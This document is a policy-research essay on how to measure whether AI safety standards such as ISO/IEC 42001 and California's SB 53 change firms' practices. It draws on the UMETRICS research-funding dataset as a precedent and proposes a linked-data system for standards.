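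That result applies only to firms that the offer persuaded to get certified. It is also valid only if the help changed hiring through certification alone, which would not be true if the consultants advised every firm they met to hire testers. The design suits small and medium-sized companies that use AI. A frontier developer can easily afford an audit, so the offer would probably not change its decision.

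Buying rules that start at different times for different agencies can be nearly as useful, since sellers rarely choose the dates. But sellers to the agencies that start late can anticipate the requirement, and a firm that sells to several agencies may face it before its main customer adopts it. A government phasing in a requirement could randomize the order in which its agencies adopt it, which would add little cost and give researchers a much stronger comparison.

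### The threshold in SB 53

Researchers can also compare developers just above a legal threshold with similar ones just below it. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so a researcher might compare models at 0.9 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26.

Computing power counts toward the law's threshold if the developer used it in the original training run or in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer when it has trained a model that meets the threshold, or has begun training one and intends to meet it. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company can therefore be covered because of one model while releasing smaller models that the law does not require it to report.

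Outsiders often cannot tell which side of the threshold a model is on, because developers tend to keep training compute secret. In a rare disclosure in December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that people often overestimate the computing power behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A study that relied on outside estimates could therefore have put many models on the wrong side of the threshold.

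Kaplan's disclosure did not identify the models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's largest models had exceeded 10^26 operations but that several of its Opus models had not. The discussion also reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, as the law's does. The two counts could still differ for a model that builds on an earlier one.

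Even with perfect data, few models would fall close to the threshold, and a developer could stay below it by ending a training run early. If a developer uses the same testers and report template for all its models, the models below the threshold would also show the law's effect.

The revenue threshold is easier to check for companies that publish accounts. However, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California State Assembly. Developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million may have prepared for duties that never applied to them, which would make them a poor comparison group.

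A change in the law's definitions could be more informative than the present thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. If the legislature then extends the law to more developers, researchers could compare the newly covered firms before and after the change. This would mostly measure the effect of the law. To learn about standards, researchers could check whether these firms become more likely to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, since large developers must describe how they incorporate international standards.

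### How many firms a study needs

Whichever design researchers choose, a small sample limits what they can detect. Some firms will hire more testers in a given year and others fewer, for reasons unrelated to any standard. Suppose these firm-level changes have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With *n* firms in each group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an effect of

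(1.96 + 0.84) × 8 × √(2 ÷ *n*) percentage points.

With 10 firms per group, this is about 10 points. With 250 per group, it is about 2 points, the size of the effect in the first example. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many firms.

Small studies can also exaggerate a standard's effect. If the true effect is 2 points and each group has 10 firms, only an estimate above about 7 points would be statistically significant in the standard's favour. A researcher who published only such estimates would report an effect at least 3.5 times its true size.

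Some of the better designs need even larger samples. In Hull's data, the averaging method for staggered adoption had standard errors 40 per cent larger, on average, than the old regression's. A study would need about twice as many firms (1.4² = 1.96) to match the old regression's precision. The randomised offer needs a larger increase. If certification has a 2-point effect but the offer raises certification by only 25 points, the study has to detect a difference of half a point between the groups. That takes 16 times as many firms, or about 4,000 per group.

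When a standard affects only one or a few firms, the usual formulas for statistical significance can be unreliable. A permutation test is an alternative. If a standard affects one of 12 developers, the researcher calculates the effect as if each of the 12 in turn had been the affected one. Even if the standard had no effect, the affected developer would have a 1 in 12 chance of showing the largest result, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/12, or about 0.083, however large the estimated effect. Reaching 0.05 would require at least 20 developers.

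If the standard affects two of the 12 developers, there are 66 possible pairs, so the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 1/66, or about 0.015. But the test assumes that every pair was equally likely to be affected. That would be hard to defend for either SB 53, which picks out developers with high revenue, or the White House accord, which companies chose whether to sign.

### Dated evidence for frontier developers

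Statistical comparison suits firms that deploy AI, such as hospitals, banks and software companies, because there could be enough of them to detect a modest effect. For frontier developers, researchers will usually learn more from dated evidence about how each company made its decisions. One method for using this evidence is process tracing, in which the researcher sets out the steps by which a standard could have changed a practice, does the same for rival explanations, and looks for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

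If Anthropic hired an outside auditor in December 2026, just before the White House accord's deadline, the timing alone would not show that the accord caused the decision. Anthropic had already announced plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and report incidents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026) reported on the announcement in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* on 17 September, 12 days before Anthropic signed the accord.

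The order of events makes it unlikely that signing the accord gave Anthropic the idea, but earlier drafts could have, because companies and officials may have been discussing them for weeks. A researcher would need to know when auditors first appeared in a draft and who proposed them. If Anthropic did, its plans shaped the accord.

The accord could still have changed when Anthropic hired an auditor or what the auditor does. A contract that copied the accord's wording and required reports to a board committee would support this, especially if earlier drafts did neither. The accord would be a more plausible cause if another signatory with no earlier plan hired its first auditor in December.

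The strength of evidence depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Suppose a researcher initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the accord brought the hiring forward. If it did, there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance of finding a memo that says so, and if it did not, a 2 per cent chance. Finding the memo multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability from 50 to about 95 per cent. Finding no memo lowers it only from 50 to about 38 per cent, because many decisions leave no such record. The 50, 40 and 2 per cent figures are judgements, so researchers should write them down before they search.

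Access is the main difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Researchers tracing a standard's effect should ask for the same right before they start. They should also ask for permission to publish the dates of key decisions, which may be less sensitive than technical details.

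## What linked data achieved for research funding

US researchers have built UMETRICS, a large dataset of linked administrative records, to learn what public spending on science achieves. Universities supply payroll and purchasing records for their research grants, and the project's staff and partners link these to data on jobs, businesses, patents and publications. Julia Lane, who wrote the NIST report on evaluating AI standards, helped found the project. UMETRICS is the nearest precedent for linked data on AI standards, although a grant is much easier to trace than a standard.

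### From stimulus reports to UMETRICS

The 2009 stimulus law required organisations that received its money to report the jobs they had created or kept. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a pilot at seven volunteer universities to count these jobs from existing records. According to *Attachment 1 MOU*, an agreement between the agencies, the pilot showed that they could easily gather and match the data.

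In June 2010 the NSF and NIH launched a larger programme, STAR METRICS, with $1 million for the first year. NIH's director, Francis Collins, expected it to produce job figures in the short term and figures on patents, publications and start-ups in the long term (Campus Technology, *NSF, NIH To Measure Federal Science Funding Impact*, 2010).

The programme recruited universities quickly, but hardly anyone could use the data. An evaluation in the National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) found that participating campuses accounted for about 39 per cent of federal research spending at universities. Each university numbered its employees by its own rules, so researchers could not follow a person who moved to another. In one university's purchasing file, only 32 per cent of 14,907 transactions had a potentially usable supplier number, and most of the rest had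 just a postcode. No independent body oversaw data quality, and some potential users thought the programme focused too narrowly on jobs.

On 1 January 2016, STAR METRICS stopped collecting data from universities and moved its resources to a searchable database of federal grants. A group of mostly large Midwestern universities had already started their own version, UMETRICS, in March 2013, using and extending the data they had prepared for STAR METRICS. The Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS) opened at the University of Michigan in January 2015 to run UMETRICS, with three years of seed money from the Sloan and Kauffman foundations. In an early presentation, IRIS set a goal of 150 campuses, which would cover 93 per cent of federal research spending at universities.

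### The records and who controls them

IRIS's *Membership and Data Transfer Agreement* (2026) asks each university for four files:

| File | What it records | Main links |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | Each grant and its funder | Research topics |
| Employees | The people each grant paid, their jobs and the dates | Later jobs and earnings, doctorates, patents, publications |
| Vendors | Purchases from suppliers | Census business files |
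| Subcontracts | Payments to other organisations for part of the research | Records about those organisations |

Grant and account numbers connect the files. A researcher can start with a grant, find a doctoral student paid from it, and follow the student into a job without using a questionnaire. The U.S. Census Bureau links the employees to its population surveys and job records, and the suppliers to its business files, according to its *UMETRICS Data*. In *Federal Funding of Doctoral Recipients*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2019) piloted a further link to a national survey of people with new doctorates.

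The partners that match the records see people's names, but they must destroy the identifying details afterwards. Other researchers work with de-identified records in a secure system. A university keeps ownership of the data it submits and can leave after a little over three years, but IRIS may keep the de-identified records, which researchers need for comparisons over time.

Member universities elect six directors to IRIS's board and the University of Michigan appoints one, according to IRIS's *Governance*. The board decides which outside organisations may work with identifiable data. Membership costs $25,000 a year, and the first submission takes about 40 hours of staff time, according to IRIS's *Membership Guide*, updated in April 2026. In return, a university receives reports on where its research money went and where its former research staff found work. It can also compare itself with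 a group of at least three other members. Foundations and NSF have paid for additional projects.

The guide describes a dataset of about 580,000 awards, $192 billion in spending, 985,000 employees and 1.2 million suppliers, from more than 100 campuses. Four more universities joined in 2025. That year, members bought more than $3.4 billion of goods and services for research, according to IRIS (2026). Their suppliers were in all 435 congressional districts and Washington, D.C. But most members are large research universities, so the data do not represent smaller colleges well.

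### Whom grants pay

The first major results came from nine universities, most of them large, public and Midwestern. In *Science Funding and Short Term Economic Activity* (2014), Weinberg, Owen-Smith and colleagues counted the people paid from federal grants there in 2012. Fewer than one in five were faculty. About a third were students, another third research staff, and a tenth postdocs, who do research on temporary contracts after a doctorate. The universities also spent almost $1 billion of research money with US suppliers and subcontractors, about two-thirds of it outside their home states.

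These figures show where the money went, but not how many of the jobs depended on it, because a technician whose grant ended might have found similar work within a week.

*Wrapping it up in a person* (Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2015) followed 3,197 people who had worked on research grants at eight universities and received doctorates between 2009 and 2011. In the year after they left, 57 per cent worked in academia, 39 per cent in industry and 4 per cent in government. Those with degrees in mathematics or computer science who went into industry earned almost $90,000 on average.

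The graduates also tended to join high-paying employers. The median workplace that hired them had a payroll of more than $90,000 per worker, compared with just over $33,000 for the median US workplace. But people with doctorates would probably have found well-paid jobs without working on a grant, and Zolas and colleagues say their results are not causal. Graduates from the same departments who had not worked on grants would have been a better comparison group. The study also could not follow people who left the United States.

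Payroll records can reveal people who did some of the work on a research project but got no credit, and so do not appear in publication databases. Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022), in *Women are credited less in science than men*, used payroll records to identify 128,859 people in 9,778 research teams and checked who was named on the teams' articles and patents. Women were 48 per cent of the workforce but only 35 per cent of the authors. After the researchers allowed for job title, days worked and differences between teams, women were 13 per cent less likely than men to be named on a given article and 58 per cent less likely on a given patent.

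For articles, the gap was about 0.4 percentage points, compared with the average team member's 3.2 per cent chance of being named on any one article. Payroll records do not measure what each person contributed, so some of the gap could reflect differences in the work they did. In a separate survey of 2,660 scientists, 43 per cent of the women and 38 per cent of the men said they had been left off a paper they had contributed to, which supports the explanation that women get less credit.

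In *Author Correction*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2023) replaced a statement about which fields had statistically significant gaps with a weaker one, that the gap "remains" in nine of 13 fields for articles and eight for patents.

Safety documents have a similar weakness to publication databases, because a developer can leave out a test that went badly. A researcher would need a full list of the developer's models or test runs to know what was missing.

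### What happened when funding fell

To estimate what funding caused, researchers needed linked records and also events that changed funding for some people but not others, for reasons unrelated to their work.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studied funding cuts in narrow federal research programmes. In 61 programmes, funding fell by at least 40 per cent in a single year and later recovered. Another 210 never had a cut that large. The study used records from 22 universities between 2001 and 2017 to compare about 1,300 people who depended on the first group of programmes with 16,700 who depended on the second.

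The cuts were temporary, which makes political or budgetary reasons more likely than a field running out of promising ideas. Researchers in such a field would have produced less even with full funding. Before the cuts, the affected researchers also had similar funding, publications and patents to the others, and the two groups' outcomes were not diverging.

The cuts reduced a researcher's yearly chance of founding a high-tech start-up by about 80 per cent of the 0.23 per cent average. Publications fell by about 15 per cent. The start-up measure is imperfect because it counts everyone who worked at a high-tech firm in its first year, not only its founders.

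Patenting, however, roughly doubled after the cuts in public funding. The linked records suggest that this reflected a shift to private funding rather than greater inventiveness. Private funding rose by 29 per cent in fields that had any, and companies often claim rights to the research they pay for. The additional patents also tended to have fewer citations. Researchers who study AI standards should be just as careful about relying on a single indicator, because a rise in safety patents could come from a change in who owns the work.

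Gross's *Retreating from Science*, which did not use UMETRICS, found some similar effects from cuts to US military funding of university research in the 1970s. Some of the affected scientists became more likely to patent, but innovation in related technologies appears to have fallen overall.

More recent studies have used funding delays and changes in the law. IRIS lists a 2024 paper by Tham, Staudt and colleagues on laboratories with a single major NIH grant. When funding stopped for more than 30 days, the probability that someone in the laboratory would not be working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent. Those who still worked in the country earned 20 per cent less than people with continuous funding.

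In a 2025 study from the same list, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff compared laboratories before and after minimum wage increases. Afterwards, the laboratories employed 7.1 per cent fewer undergraduates and more graduate students. Undergraduates affected by the increases were also less likely to go on to doctoral study. The minimum wage is a useful precedent for AI standards because it is a rule rather than a payment, and it takes effect in different places at different times, as buying rules can.

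### Following AI researchers into companies

The Industries of Ideas project uses UMETRICS to find companies that benefit from AI research, by looking for employers that hire people who have worked on AI research grants. Industry codes identify few of these companies, as Texas found when a new code for AI matched only 298 firms.

In *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg started with 3,143 lead researchers on NSF grants who had presented at major AI conferences. They used university records to link these researchers to more than 46,000 other people, including about 30,000 students and trainees. Many of these people may never publish a paper, so a search of publications would miss them.

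The first full trial was in Ohio and covered AI and electric vehicles. The Social Science Research Council's *Assessing the Impacts of NSF/TIP Investments on Regional Firms and Jobs* describes four steps:

1. Machine learning models identify relevant grants and publications.
2. University records identify the people and suppliers that the research money paid.
3. Ohio's wage records identify employers that hired those people, while the purchasing records identify suppliers.
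4. The wage records then give a picture of everyone who works for these employers.

IRIS's *Expanding the Industries of Ideas* charts the industries that employed former AI grant staff in Ohio between 2010 and 2024. The largest flow was from research on engineering and applications into manufacturing. Another large flow was from fundamental research into professional, scientific and technical services. The pilot was designed to describe these flows, not to estimate the grants' effects. A manufacturer might hire an AI researcher because it is already growing for other reasons.

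Lane and colleagues also used public workforce data to produce a first national estimate that AI research investments affect more than 36 million American workers. This figure appears to count everyone in the industries concerned, including many people whose jobs have little to do with AI, so it is better to treat it as the number of people in industries that AI research might affect.

NSF has awarded the project $10 million to expand over three years. The project plans to start extending the data with New Jersey in the first year, add eight to ten other states in the second, and give them the tools to run the system in the third. Arkansas is also a partner. IRIS's project page from 2026 still describes this as planned work and gives results only for Ohio.

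The economist Diane Coyle raised doubts about this kind of measurement at a 2024 workshop, according to the introduction to Orrell's collection. She warned that relying on a database of journals from one publisher, Elsevier, could introduce bias, and questioned whether such labour-intensive methods could work on a large scale and produce results soon enough.

Starting with conference speakers, as Lane and colleagues did, avoids depending on Elsevier but could still miss people who apply AI in fields with their own conferences. A system for AI standards that started with companies' safety documents would have a similar bias. The expansion will be a better test of scale than the pilot, since each state has its own wage records, rules and universities.

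### Whether funders decided differently

UMETRICS has supported dozens of papers and books. There is much less evidence that it has changed how anyone distributes research money.

Universities use IRIS's reports largely to argue for funding. The membership guide suggests using them to show the effect of research in a politician's district, to write publicity and to brief donors. It also mentions tools for managing research, but gives no example of a decision they changed. IRIS reported in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) that members had used seven custom reports to demonstrate the value of their research.

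The findings have also appeared in national debates. In 2017, when the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's budget by $5.8 billion, the broadcaster NPR cited the study by Weinberg and colleagues in an article (IRIS, 2017). This shows that the study reached people who followed the debate, but not that it changed a legislator's vote.

Some findings could help funders design grants. IRIS (2022) describes a study by Ohio State University researchers, which found that NIH funding had its largest effects on papers that the grants' lead researchers did not co-write. The researchers advised funders to consider everyone a grant supports. A funder could do this by changing how it judges a grant's results, but IRIS does not report that any did.

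UMETRICS has influenced plans for evaluation more directly. Lane and colleagues say their method of following people was recommended by the task force that planned a national computing resource for AI researchers. But Lane was on the task force, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the method had persuaded outsiders.

No public account appears to document a funder moving money from one programme to another because of UMETRICS. It may have happened without being documented, since officials seldom record which study persuaded them. Researchers could test the data's influence by asking officials how they would divide a budget, showing the UMETRICS findings to a randomly chosen half of them, and then asking everyone again.

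IRIS's governance may also make such decisions less likely. Universities elect most of its board and pay its fees, and they have more reason to publicise the benefits of research than to identify programmes that deserve less money. A data system for standards could have the same problem if the firms that follow a standard decided which questions researchers could ask.

### Why standards are harder to trace

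When a university pays a student from a grant, its payroll system records the person, the date and the grant's account. A company that begins testing more carefully because of a standard may create no comparable record, since it pays its testers from the same budget as before. A researcher with the company's entire payroll could count the testers but could not tell which of them it employed because of the standard.

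| | Research grant | AI safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | The award date | Possibly the first draft, publication or the firm's decision to adopt |
| Money | Payments from the grant's account | Often none, apart from fees for audits and outside help |
| People | Those the grant paid | Staff who may have done the same work before |
| Who is affected | The research team and its suppliers | Possibly any firm that reads the standard, including uncertified ones |
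| Events that help show causes | Cuts and delays that affect some teams | Requirements that start on different dates for different firms |

Purchase records are the closest equivalent to grant records. If a company pays a certifier or an outside testing firm, its accounts show the date, the amount and the supplier. But purchase records will miss work done by the company's own staff.

A company could create a better record by setting up an internal account code for its work on a standard and having staff charge their hours to it. This would show when the work began and how much time it took. But the hours could include writing policies as well as testing models, and employees might fill in their timesheets carelessly.

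Universities also had stronger reasons to share records than AI companies do. Universities that received stimulus money had to report jobs anyway. Universities in general depend heavily on public funding, and IRIS's reports help them defend it. They compete for staff and grants, but a list of laboratory suppliers gives a rival little advantage.

AI developers have more to lose than universities from sharing data, and less to gain. Their test records could help competitors, attackers or lawyers preparing a case against them. Developers would also worry about public records laws if a public university held the data. IRIS tells private universities that Michigan law lets it withhold confidential research data under certain conditions, such as when it has signed a confidentiality agreement. Developers would probably want at least this much protection.

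Other organisations have better reasons to take part. A hospital software firm might want to know how much similar firms spend on certification and which customers require it. Certifiers could learn whether their audits improve firms' practices, although some may not want this tested.

### A first version for standards

A first version could study ISO/IEC 42001 in firms that use AI, since there should eventually be enough of them for a statistical comparison. A university could run a pilot with about ten volunteer firms and two certifiers. If it worked, the university could recruit 100 or more firms through certifiers, ideally when the firms first apply for certification. Firms waiting to be certified would provide a baseline and an early comparison group. The university would also need some firms with no plans to seek certification.

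The records could resemble the UMETRICS files:

| File | Contents | Supplier | When to add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Dates of the decision to adopt, audits and certificates; the products covered | Firms and certifiers | Pilot |
| Purchases | Dates and amounts of payments to certifiers, consultants and outside testers | Firms' accounts | Pilot |
| AI systems | Release dates, the dates of the last tests, and whether a test delayed a release | Firms' product teams | Pilot, for a few systems; all systems later |
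| Staff | Hours spent on testing and AI governance each quarter | Firms' personnel records | Second year |
| Public records | Contracts, job adverts, safety documents, patents and incidents | The university | Gradually, starting with contracts |

Researchers could measure the hours a firm spends on testing without employees' names. Leaving out names would remove one of the most sensitive parts of UMETRICS, but researchers could not then follow testers who change jobs. Each firm should supply its legal name and registration number from the start, because missing and inconsistent identifiers made the STAR METRICS files hard to link.

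The pilot should first check whether the records exist. Each firm could spend up to 40 hours, the time IRIS estimates for a first submission, looking for five years of data. If seven of the ten firms cannot say when they last tested a product before releasing it, the researchers should choose another measure or stop, because recruiting 90 more firms would only add data with the same gaps.

Members would need something useful in return before the study had results. The university could send each firm a report comparing the cost and duration of its certification with the average for at least ten similar firms. The report could also list the public buyers that require ISO/IEC 42001. Procurement records contain much of this information, but few small firms have time to search thousands of tenders.

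Participating firms should help decide which data to collect and how to protect them. But independent researchers and public representatives should hold a majority on the board, and no firm should be able to block a finding that certification made no difference. Outside researchers could apply to use de-identified records in a secure system, as they do at IRIS.

A fee of $25,000 would discourage many small firms. If 100 firms each paid $2,000 a year, the income would be $200,000, probably enough for only one or two staff. Governments or foundations would therefore have to pay most of the costs, at least initially. They should commit money for several years, because the study would lose much of its value if data collection stopped soon after the firms were certified.

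Frontier developers would need a separate arrangement, since there are so few of them that an average could reveal an individual developer's data. A developer could let its outside auditor send the university a short record for each model, with the dates of the last dangerous-capability test, the release decision and the release. The auditor could check these dates against the developer's logs without sending the logs. Even a few years of such records would help researchers see whether a new standard changed the order or timing of a developer's decisions.

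The committee that maintains ISO/IEC 42001 should be involved before the data arrive. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so this one should come up for review around 2028. A pilot starting in 2027 could give the committee early evidence on costs and staffing, though probably not on harm. The committee could state in advance which findings would lead it to change the text. Researchers could later check whether it made those changes, which would provide clearer evidence of the data's influence than UMETRICS has produced for research funding.
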